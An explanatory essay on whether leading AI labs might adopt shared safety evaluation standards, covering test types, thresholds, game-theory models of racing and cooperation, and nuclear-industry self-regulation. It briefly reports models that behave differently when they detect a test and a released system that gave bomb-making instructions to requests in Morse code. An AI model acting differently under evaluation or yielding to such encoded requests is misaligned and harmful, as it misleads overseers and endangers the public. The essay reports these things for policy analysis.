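# Will AI labs agree on shared safety evaluation standards?

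## What a shared safety evaluation standard would consist of

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, GPT and Gemini, run safety evaluations on each major new model before releasing it. These are structured tests of whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether the safeguards around it hold. Each company publishes the results with the model in a system card, which some labs call a model card. Each lab largely chooses its own test methods and thresholds, which are the levels of ability or risk at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, a delay or no release. A shared standard would be a written test method, threshold or reporting rule that several labs apply in the same way.

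### What the tests measure

A test of dangerous ability measures how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites a finding that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. Nobody can test the feared outcome itself, so labs use stand-ins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says such an evaluation measures performance on "proxy tasks" that give strong evidence of how close a model is to a threshold. A proxy can be as simple as a multiple-choice exam, or it can be a human uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help and the lab measures how far they get.

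Labs also test a model's behaviour, or "propensity", because ability alone does not determine how likely harm is. A mild example is the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses at factual questions when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put that rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported a rate of 17.4% for Meta's much weaker Muse Ember, which it achieved mostly by declining to answer 64% of the questions. Behaviour tests are less reliable when models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in it, as some do according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

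Tests of safeguards assume that a system has a dangerous ability and try to get past the defences meant to block it. The 2026 Singapore agenda mentions a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. Its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered after the system had been released.

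The results of all these tests depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of general ability tests at different effort settings. The model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. If a danger threshold were set at 50 on such a scale, two labs could test the same model at different settings and reach opposite conclusions. Errors from elicitation mostly make a model look less dangerous than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

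### Five things to agree on

Labs could agree on any of the following without agreeing on the rest:

1. Risk categories: which dangers to test for, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Test methods: the tasks, the elicitation effort, the comparison group and the scoring.
3. Thresholds: how much ability or risk is too much.
4. Consequences: what a lab must do once a model crosses a threshold.
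5. Outside checks: who, other than the lab, runs the tests or reviews the results.

Labs can set different thresholds for the same risk, as their policies on biological and chemical weapons show. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models and studies the labs' rules, compares the frontier safety policies of twelve companies. A frontier safety policy is a lab's published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. In the versions METR quoted in December 2025, some of which have since been revised, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all listed biological and chemical weapons as a risk category. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background both to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. OpenAI's was meaningful help to novices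 in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's required additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Suppose a model can guide a science graduate through making a known chemical agent, giving much more help than the tools of 2021 did, but cannot help release it. On a plain reading, that model meets OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's depends on an estimate of the harm.

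Labs that adopted identically worded thresholds could still apply them differently. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that thresholds can be "fairly abstract", which makes it hard for a lab to tell when a model has definitively reached one. Labs therefore add a safety buffer. They choose an easier set of tests and treat a pass as a sign that the model is still some distance short of the real threshold, measured in months or computing power. Two labs with the same threshold but different buffers would start adding safeguards at different times.

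The policies also differed in what happened when a model reached a threshold. OpenAI's policy held back a model at its "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it required safeguards even during development. Anthropic's policy set required safeguards for each threshold. The three chief executives all wrote in mid-2026 that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that they disagreed about who should oversee the testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the US aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that polices US stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

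### Three routes to a standard

A committee can write a shared standard that settles the details on which labs tend to differ. In September 2026, several companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined Artificial Analysis (2026) in an alliance to set a common test of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. But a committee cannot make anyone use its standard, and none of the three labs was among the alliance's launch partners.

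Practice can also spread by imitation. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one, which is fast for a voluntary practice. The companies copied the form, chiefly the risk categories and the idea of a threshold, but each chose its own numbers and wording.

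Law looks like the strongest route to a shared standard, but its effect depends on what the text requires. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers must publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, both provisions let the developer choose where to set the threshold, so a lab can comply fully without sharing any threshold with its rivals.

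### The parties

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and went public in autumn 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is strongest among consumers and is still privately held. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which also owns the chips, cloud and search engine through which its models reach people.

Among the other developers, Meta sells closed models and gives away open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Microsoft relies heavily on other companies' models, and Mistral is a French developer best known for open-weight models. The leading Chinese labs are Moonshot AI (whose model is Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). METR's list of twelve published safety policies included those of Meta, xAI and Microsoft, but none from Mistral or any Chinese lab.

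Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or review safety claims, usually with access that the lab grants. Governments also have testing institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with the labs.

### How far three labs dominate

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. As of late 2026, most come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index of general ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, scored 44. The three labs were close together in October on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best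 models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Business spending on AI is concentrated as well. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that frontier labs took 69% of the $177 billion a year that businesses spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Anthropic had 55% of spending on direct access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. An earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found that OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys differ in date and measure, but each investor found that the company it had invested in ranked first. Google's rank also varies between surveys. It was third in Menlo's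 estimate, but in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of the organisations surveyed used Google's cloud or Gemini in production, against 41% for OpenAI.

Some commentators count two leading labs rather than three. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google as the survivors because OpenAI's operating losses in the previous quarter were 24 times Anthropic's. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had named Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders.

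Others think three is too few. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The analyst Patience accepted that description in *Patience on AI* (2026). The model's index score of 44 is evidence against it, although a version of the model led one of the nine tests behind the index.

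The description is most clearly wrong about usage. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from dozens of labs, open-weight models handled 78% of the traffic in late November 2026, up from 31% a year before. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Much of the open-weight traffic goes to Chinese models. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026, *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*) reported that Chinese models had handled more OpenRouter traffic than American ones for 27 weeks running. They also received 89% of what US businesses spent on open models.

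For a safety standard, the lag in ability matters more than market share. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this model, GLM-5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled trial, at about $1,000 each. If the lag holds, a cyber threshold that only the three labs respected would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year. But estimates of the lag depend on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its general index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

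### What could move the labs, and how

Five pressures might lead the three labs to agree on a shared standard. Each depends on several steps, any of which can fail.

- A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe works only if each lab believes that a disaster at a rival would hurt it too, that common tests would make one less likely, and that the others will keep to them. Without outside checks the last belief has little to rest on.
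- Competition can push either way. Customers who compared safety results before buying would give a lab with good results a reason to want common tests. Large labs may also welcome a certification process because they already have the lawyers and security staff for it, while start-ups do not; critics quoted by Axios fear exactly this. In the other direction, a test that delays a release costs sales, and Google's fall from 21% to 9% of programming-interface spending in one year, on Menlo's figures, suggests how fast customers can move.
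- Press coverage has to expose a failure and make it expensive, by way of customers, investors or legislators. The lab then has to respond by changing its tests, and its rivals have to adopt the same change. Since a scandal usually concerns one company, that last step is the doubtful one.
- Employees have leverage because they are hard to replace. They would need to use it for common rules and not only for more caution at their own lab, and colleagues at the other two labs would have to win the same concession.
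- Engineers who test each other's models can discover where their methods disagree and settle on one procedure. Managers must then let that procedure decide releases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts some of this research as an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. Those are the methods on which two labs would have to agree before their results meant the same thing.

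## What game theory predicts for three dominant labs

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show which facts affect whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on shared standards, and outsiders can change some of those facts. It cannot forecast what the labs will do, because nobody knows their exact payoffs. The figures in the worked examples are round numbers for illustration.

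### A test that no lab would run alone

Suppose a thorough safety test costs a lab c, counting the sales it loses while the release waits. Because the lab fixes what it finds, the test cuts the chance of a catastrophe by d. A catastrophe at any lab would cost every lab L, whether through lost customers, emergency laws or physical destruction. A lab that decides for itself sets its own cost against its own benefit, and tests only if

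dL > c

When n labs all test, the chance of catastrophe falls by nd, so every lab comes out ahead if

ndL > c

Some tests cost more than dL but less than ndL. No lab will run such a test alone, even though every lab would gain if they all ran it.

Take three labs, a loss of $500 billion each, a risk reduction of 0.1% per lab and a cost of $1 billion. Testing alone brings a lab $0.5 billion of protection for $1 billion, so it declines. If all three test, each gets $1.5 billion of protection for the same $1 billion, and all three should agree to do it. But a lab that lets the other two test gets $1 billion of protection for nothing. Each lab's net gain, in billions of dollars, looks like this:

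| | Both other labs test | Neither other lab tests |
|---|---|---|
| This lab tests | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| This lab does not test | +1.0 | 0 |

The example assumes that the labs have equal costs and equal losses, that small risks add up, that a lab acts on a bad result, and that each lab counts only its own losses. If L were above $1 trillion, each lab would test without any agreement. But L is limited because a company cannot lose more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that companies may give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason. The value of d is even harder to estimate, and two labs that disagree about it may disagree about whether a test is worth running.

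All three labs already test their models without a common agreement. Some tests must therefore benefit a lab enough to justify running them, or customers and laws must provide the remaining incentive. The dilemma applies to additional testing, such as another month of elicitation or a human uplift trial in place of a multiple-choice exam.

On these numbers, the agreement survives the arrival of a fourth lab that does not test. Each of the three still gets $1.5 billion of protection for $1 billion, and the fourth gets its protection free. But the fourth lab could raise c or lower d. If impatient customers move to it and each of the three loses another $0.5 billion in sales, the gain from the agreement is gone. The fourth lab may instead release a model with the same dangerous ability a few months later. The tests would then only delay the danger, and the agreement would no longer pay once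 d fell below about 0.067%. This is an obvious worry in cybersecurity, where open-weight models follow so closely.

The three also have no member to spare. Two labs that test get $1 billion of protection for $1 billion, and only break even.

### Keeping a promise that it pays to break

The table describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody cheated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs in July 2026, but it was discussing a slowdown rather than testing. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, rejects the label. Whether the label fits depends on the payoffs. In the example, a lab that puts L above $1 trillion has no incentive to cheat.

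If the labs played this game once, none of them would test. But they play it every time they release a model, so each can punish the others. Suppose each lab tests as long as everyone has tested so far, and stops for good once anyone has cheated. Call a lab's payoff per period T when it cheats while the others test, R when all test and P when none do. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now. It is low if the lab is impatient or doubts that the game will continue.

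A lab that keeps the agreement earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A lab that cheats earns T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the minimum is 0.5. The testing example happens to have the same minimum, since (1.0 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0) = 0.5.

All of this supposes that the others notice the cheating after one period. If it takes them k periods, the cheater collects T for all of that time, and the condition becomes

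δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If discovery takes four periods (k = 4), the minimum discount factor δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. At that minimum, a lab values a payoff at the time of discovery half as much as the same payoff today. If a period is three months, discovery takes a year, and what happens afterwards will not deter a lab that expects the contest for leadership to be over by then.

Meeting the condition makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with human and AI players, notes that mutual cheating is also an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choices.

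### What an outside check is worth

Cheating on a safety test is easy to hide. A lab can run the agreed tasks with little elicitation effort and publish the reassuring score, and its rivals may learn the truth only from an incident. A third-party evaluator with good access shortens the detection delay, k. If it cuts the delay from four periods to one, the minimum discount factor for cooperation drops from 0.84 back to 0.5.

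The evaluator need not check every release. Suppose it catches a cheating lab with probability q in each period. The condition is then

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]

With the same payoffs and a one-in-four chance of detection in each period, the minimum is 0.8. Surprise inspections that take four periods on average to catch a cheater therefore deter slightly better than an audit that always takes four, because they might catch the cheater immediately.

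Heavier penalties also help, but less than one might expect. So far, the only punishment considered has been the collapse of the agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies repeated games to AI governance, proves that no other arrangement sustains permanent full cooperation better if the other labs cannot push a cheater's payoff below P. The paper leaves open whether harsher punishments could do more where they are possible. Suppose a fine or a lost contract lowers the cheater's later payoff from 1 to −1. With a four-period delay in detection, the minimum discount factor falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Prompt detection without a fine lowers it to 0.5.

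Each lab will pay no more for such checks than it gains from cooperating, which in the testing example is $0.5 billion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the same point about two governments that consider pausing their AI programmes. In its model, unless someone monitors them, each government does best by advancing, whatever the other does. A government that cheats also loses less if it is caught late.

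The harder problem is false alarms. The same model can score very differently at different effort settings, so an honest lab may appear to be cheating. If the labs abandoned testing for good after one accusation, a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter would end the agreement after five years on average, even if nobody broke it. Under a workable rule, labs would have to forgive some apparent violations, but that makes cheating more tempting. Askell and colleagues noted a related difficulty, that companies cannot clearly distinguish keeping an agreement from breaking it when its terms are unclear. A written test method makes that distinction clearer. It has some value even if its threshold is lenient, because without it no lab can say what a rival has failed to do.

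### Testing because the others will

Suppose customers or courts punish a lab that skips a test its rivals ran, lowering the payoff for cheating from 5 to 2. Mutual testing still yields 3, mutual neglect 1, and testing alone 0. Each lab now prefers to test if the others test, and to skip testing if the others skip it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

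With two labs, each should test if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. With three, assuming the high payoff requires all of them to test, a lab that treats the others' decisions as independent should test only if it thinks each is at least about 71% likely to. If a fourth lab is also needed, the threshold rises to 79%. In this game a credible announcement can be enough to get every lab to test, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does little.

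Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, generalised the calculation. A company cooperates if the expected value of doing so, weighted by its belief about its rivals, beats the expected value of defecting. Five things therefore favour cooperation:

- confidence that the others will cooperate;
- a large gain when everyone does;
- a small loss for a company that cooperates while others do not;
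- a small gain for a company that defects while others cooperate;
- a large loss when everyone defects.

A company that shows more trust gives its rivals reason to do the same, and one that shows less can have the opposite effect. Cooperation is harder in a close race, since a small advantage may then decide who leads. A 2019 paper argued that analysing a single round makes the problem look worse than it is, because repeated contact gives companies a chance to build trust and to retaliate. It added a qualification that has become more relevant since then, which is that the race resembles a single round after all if AI progress is fast enough.

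Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game may depend on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Racing" means developing at full speed at all times, and "pacing" means that the leader waits for safety knowledge and its rival to catch up.

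When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Between these ranges, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The boundaries depend on how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, how much a rival's progress lowers them, and how fast safety advances. In one numerical example from the middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races even though the difference is small.

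Delays in seeing rivals' progress matter here, as they did in the repeated dilemma. If firms see each other's progress only at deployment, a firm can build a lead in secret. For part of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the lag stays below a critical length, but where the risk is high enough, pacing can hold at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, embedded in the labs, could shorten the lag.

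The firms in the game-theoretic model agree on speed rather than on tests. A shared safety threshold would roughly amount to an agreement on speed if it required every lab to hold back a dangerous model, but a shared test without consequences would not change the race.

People in experiments behave somewhat like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to respond to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind in which a safe move advances a company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also raise the company's private risk of a setback, and whoever leads after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. Volunteers' choices in a short game are weak evidence of how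 a board of directors would act. Still, the pattern suggests watching the lab in third place, since it has the most to gain from a shortcut.

### Whose test becomes the common one

Labs can fail to agree even when none of them wants to cheat. Each has built its own tests, trained staff to run them and learned how its models score. Each may want a common method but prefer that the others adopt its own.

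Suppose each of two labs gets a payoff of 3 if both use its own method, 2 if both use the other's, and 0 if they use different methods. If they choose at the same time without talking, and neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, each sticks to its own method 60% of the time in equilibrium, and they end up with the same method only 48% of the time. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where.

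Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared ways to resolve a battle of the sexes, in which the parties want a common standard but each prefers its own. In a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, one party commits to its standard and the others may follow. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixture, in which the parties negotiate but any of them may commit early, does better still. Committees are slow because each member can insist on its own proposal and hope that the others give in first, which Farrell and Saloner call a "war of attrition". David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, asked whether such delays reflect a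 battle of the sexes or parties being slow to reveal what they know. AI labs also have information to conceal, including how badly their unreleased models would do on a rival's test.

A standard of this kind needs little policing, because a lab that leaves it loses the benefit of sharing it. Common risk categories and reporting formats seem to be of this kind. They take little effort to follow, and outsiders can check a lab's compliance from its published report. Thresholds and consequences are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since every lab would like the others to be strict while it ships. Agreement should therefore come early on categories and formats, and late on thresholds and consequences. Test methods fall somewhere in between. Choosing the tasks is mostly a matter of coordination, but thorough elicitation takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a lab has done.

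### What a race does to precautions

So far each lab has had two options, to test or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the first advanced AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

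If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because precautions reduce a team's chance of winning by less when the race depends mostly on ability.

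If the teams know each other's abilities, only the gap between the best two counts. The leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking it unattractive, which puts its safety at the size of its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each lab knows | Three labs, e = 1 | Three labs, e = 0.5 | Four labs, e = 1 |
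|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Every lab's ability | 53% | 32% | 61% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every column of the table, but not for all values of μ and e. When both are low, knowing every team's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With three labs and both values at 0.5, for example, the risk is 75% with public knowledge and 81% with private knowledge. The risk is still lowest, at 67%, when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own.

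This finding is compatible with the case for outside checks because the two concern different situations. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model race once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can use information only to calculate how much safety to give up. In a repeated game, labs can use information to punish a cheat. An evaluator could therefore tell the other labs whether a company ran the agreed test properly without revealing the score. Some information would still reach rivals, because announcing that a model has crossed a threshold also reveals how capable it is.

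*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed.

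In the example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they acted together. The prize accounts for most of that difference. If one lab slows to the pace that is best for the three together and the others respond as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow a common rule, it falls to 6%.

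In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. Gan applies this result, the most relevant one for testing, to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies, including the three labs or their parents, promised internal controls and an independent auditor. He concludes that the accord can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

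The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that labs use half their computing power for research. If he starts from 25% instead, the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two ways of calculating it. The finding that labs use part of any safety gain to move faster seems more robust than the size of the effect. It also implies that a standard's consequences matter more than its test methods.

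*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one company supplies a language model and several firms build competing products on it. In this market, competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of a safer model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models to other businesses, so their customers may want common tests more than the labs do.

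### How well the labs match the players

Several of game theory's assumptions fit the three labs well. There are few of them, they know one another, and they interact again at every release. Their AI systems are also close in ability, which makes game theory's race models more relevant and agreement harder.

The assumption of equal payoffs fits these labs poorly, because Google has a search engine and a cloud business to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI. Suppose that in the first example one lab's cost is $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion. That lab refuses, because the protection it would get is worth only $1.5 billion, and the other two then merely break even. If all three had agreed, they would have gained $0.9 billion in total. The other two could make agreement worthwhile for all three by paying the reluctant lab slightly more than $50 million each. A jointly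 funded testing body could do this quietly by charging its members unequal fees.

Most of the models also treat a company as a single decision-maker that wants only profit. Askell and colleagues found this implausible but used it as a near-worst case, because they thought people's other motives mostly favour caution. However, concern for safety may also encourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players such as the United States and China, describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a player has an additional reason to build AI first because it believes its own would be safer than its rival's. A lab founded to build AI responsibly could fall into this trap.

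The weakest assumption is that the group of labs is closed. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan allow more players, but they give every player the same technology. None of these models includes developers who trail three leaders by months and give their AI models away. Such developers could make the leaders' agreement worthless, or they could matter little if the worst dangers appear only at the frontier. Their effect probably differs from one risk to another.

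### Agreeing in order to forestall a law

Labs may also adopt a standard because they fear a stricter one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how voluntary improvements by companies can prevent a law. The public has to spend time and money to campaign for one, and if companies have already improved their conduct, the law would add less and the campaign may no longer be worthwhile.

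Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If the labs do nothing, campaigning is worthwhile. If they adopt a voluntary standard worth 6, the law would add only 4, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning, and the labs would avoid the most demanding part of the law. If a scandal cuts the cost of campaigning to 1, the labs must offer a standard worth 9 to have the same effect.

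Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where the threat had grown. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a set of experiments in the *American Political Science Review*, found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

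That gives the three labs a reason to want one standard instead of three. It also brings back the original dilemma, because if the shared standard prevents a law, a lab that stays out escapes the law too. The temptation to stay out is weaker than in an industry of hundreds of companies, because each of the three large labs can see that the standard might not prevent the law if it stays out. A fourth company's refusal to join can have the same result.

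The theory is little help in predicting whether the tests would be any good. To forestall a law, the labs need a standard that satisfies the public and its representatives, who cannot easily tell a rigorous test from a superficial one. The strength of the standard should also rise and fall with the political threat. If Congress loses interest, raising the cost of a campaign in the example to 8, the labs need to offer only 2.

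## What happened when other industries policed themselves

In the United States, nuclear operators, chemical companies and stockbrokers each have an industry body that polices them. The nuclear body inspects its members closely and seems to have made reactors safer. The chemical industry's programme let companies grade themselves, and its members cut pollution no faster than companies outside it. The brokers' body has legal powers to fine and expel members, but its critics say it uses them too leniently.

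### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, INPO aims higher than the minimum set by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO sets goals and lets each utility decide how to meet them.

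The utilities feared one another's accidents. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. Investors also expected an accident at one utility to hurt the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study in which the shares of electrical utilities as a group lost value after Three Mile Island.

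INPO relies mainly on plant inspections. In 1991 it evaluated each plant about every 17 months, and two decades later it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Each inspection team has about 20 members, some on loan from other utilities. About 13,000 experts had taken part over the years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. These experts take what they learn back to their own plants, so the inspections also spread good practice.

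INPO reports its findings to the company and then announces every plant's grade at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. An executive with a badly run plant therefore sits among colleagues who know about it and whose own companies would suffer if it failed. The rating also affects what the utility pays for insurance. If a company is slow to act, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, this pressure has led to changes of leadership and even shutdowns. After some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives reviewed the institute and gave it more authority.

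INPO does not show its grades to the public. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, says confidentiality helps make it work, along with tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates. Plant staff presumably speak more freely when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a court case.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over utilities, but it can share what it finds with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet". INPO made only those two disclosures in about twenty years, but each utility knew it could make another.

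This arrangement has drawbacks for the public. GAO found that the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's reports on the same plants. It accused the regulator of shielding the documents and failing to address the problems in them, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

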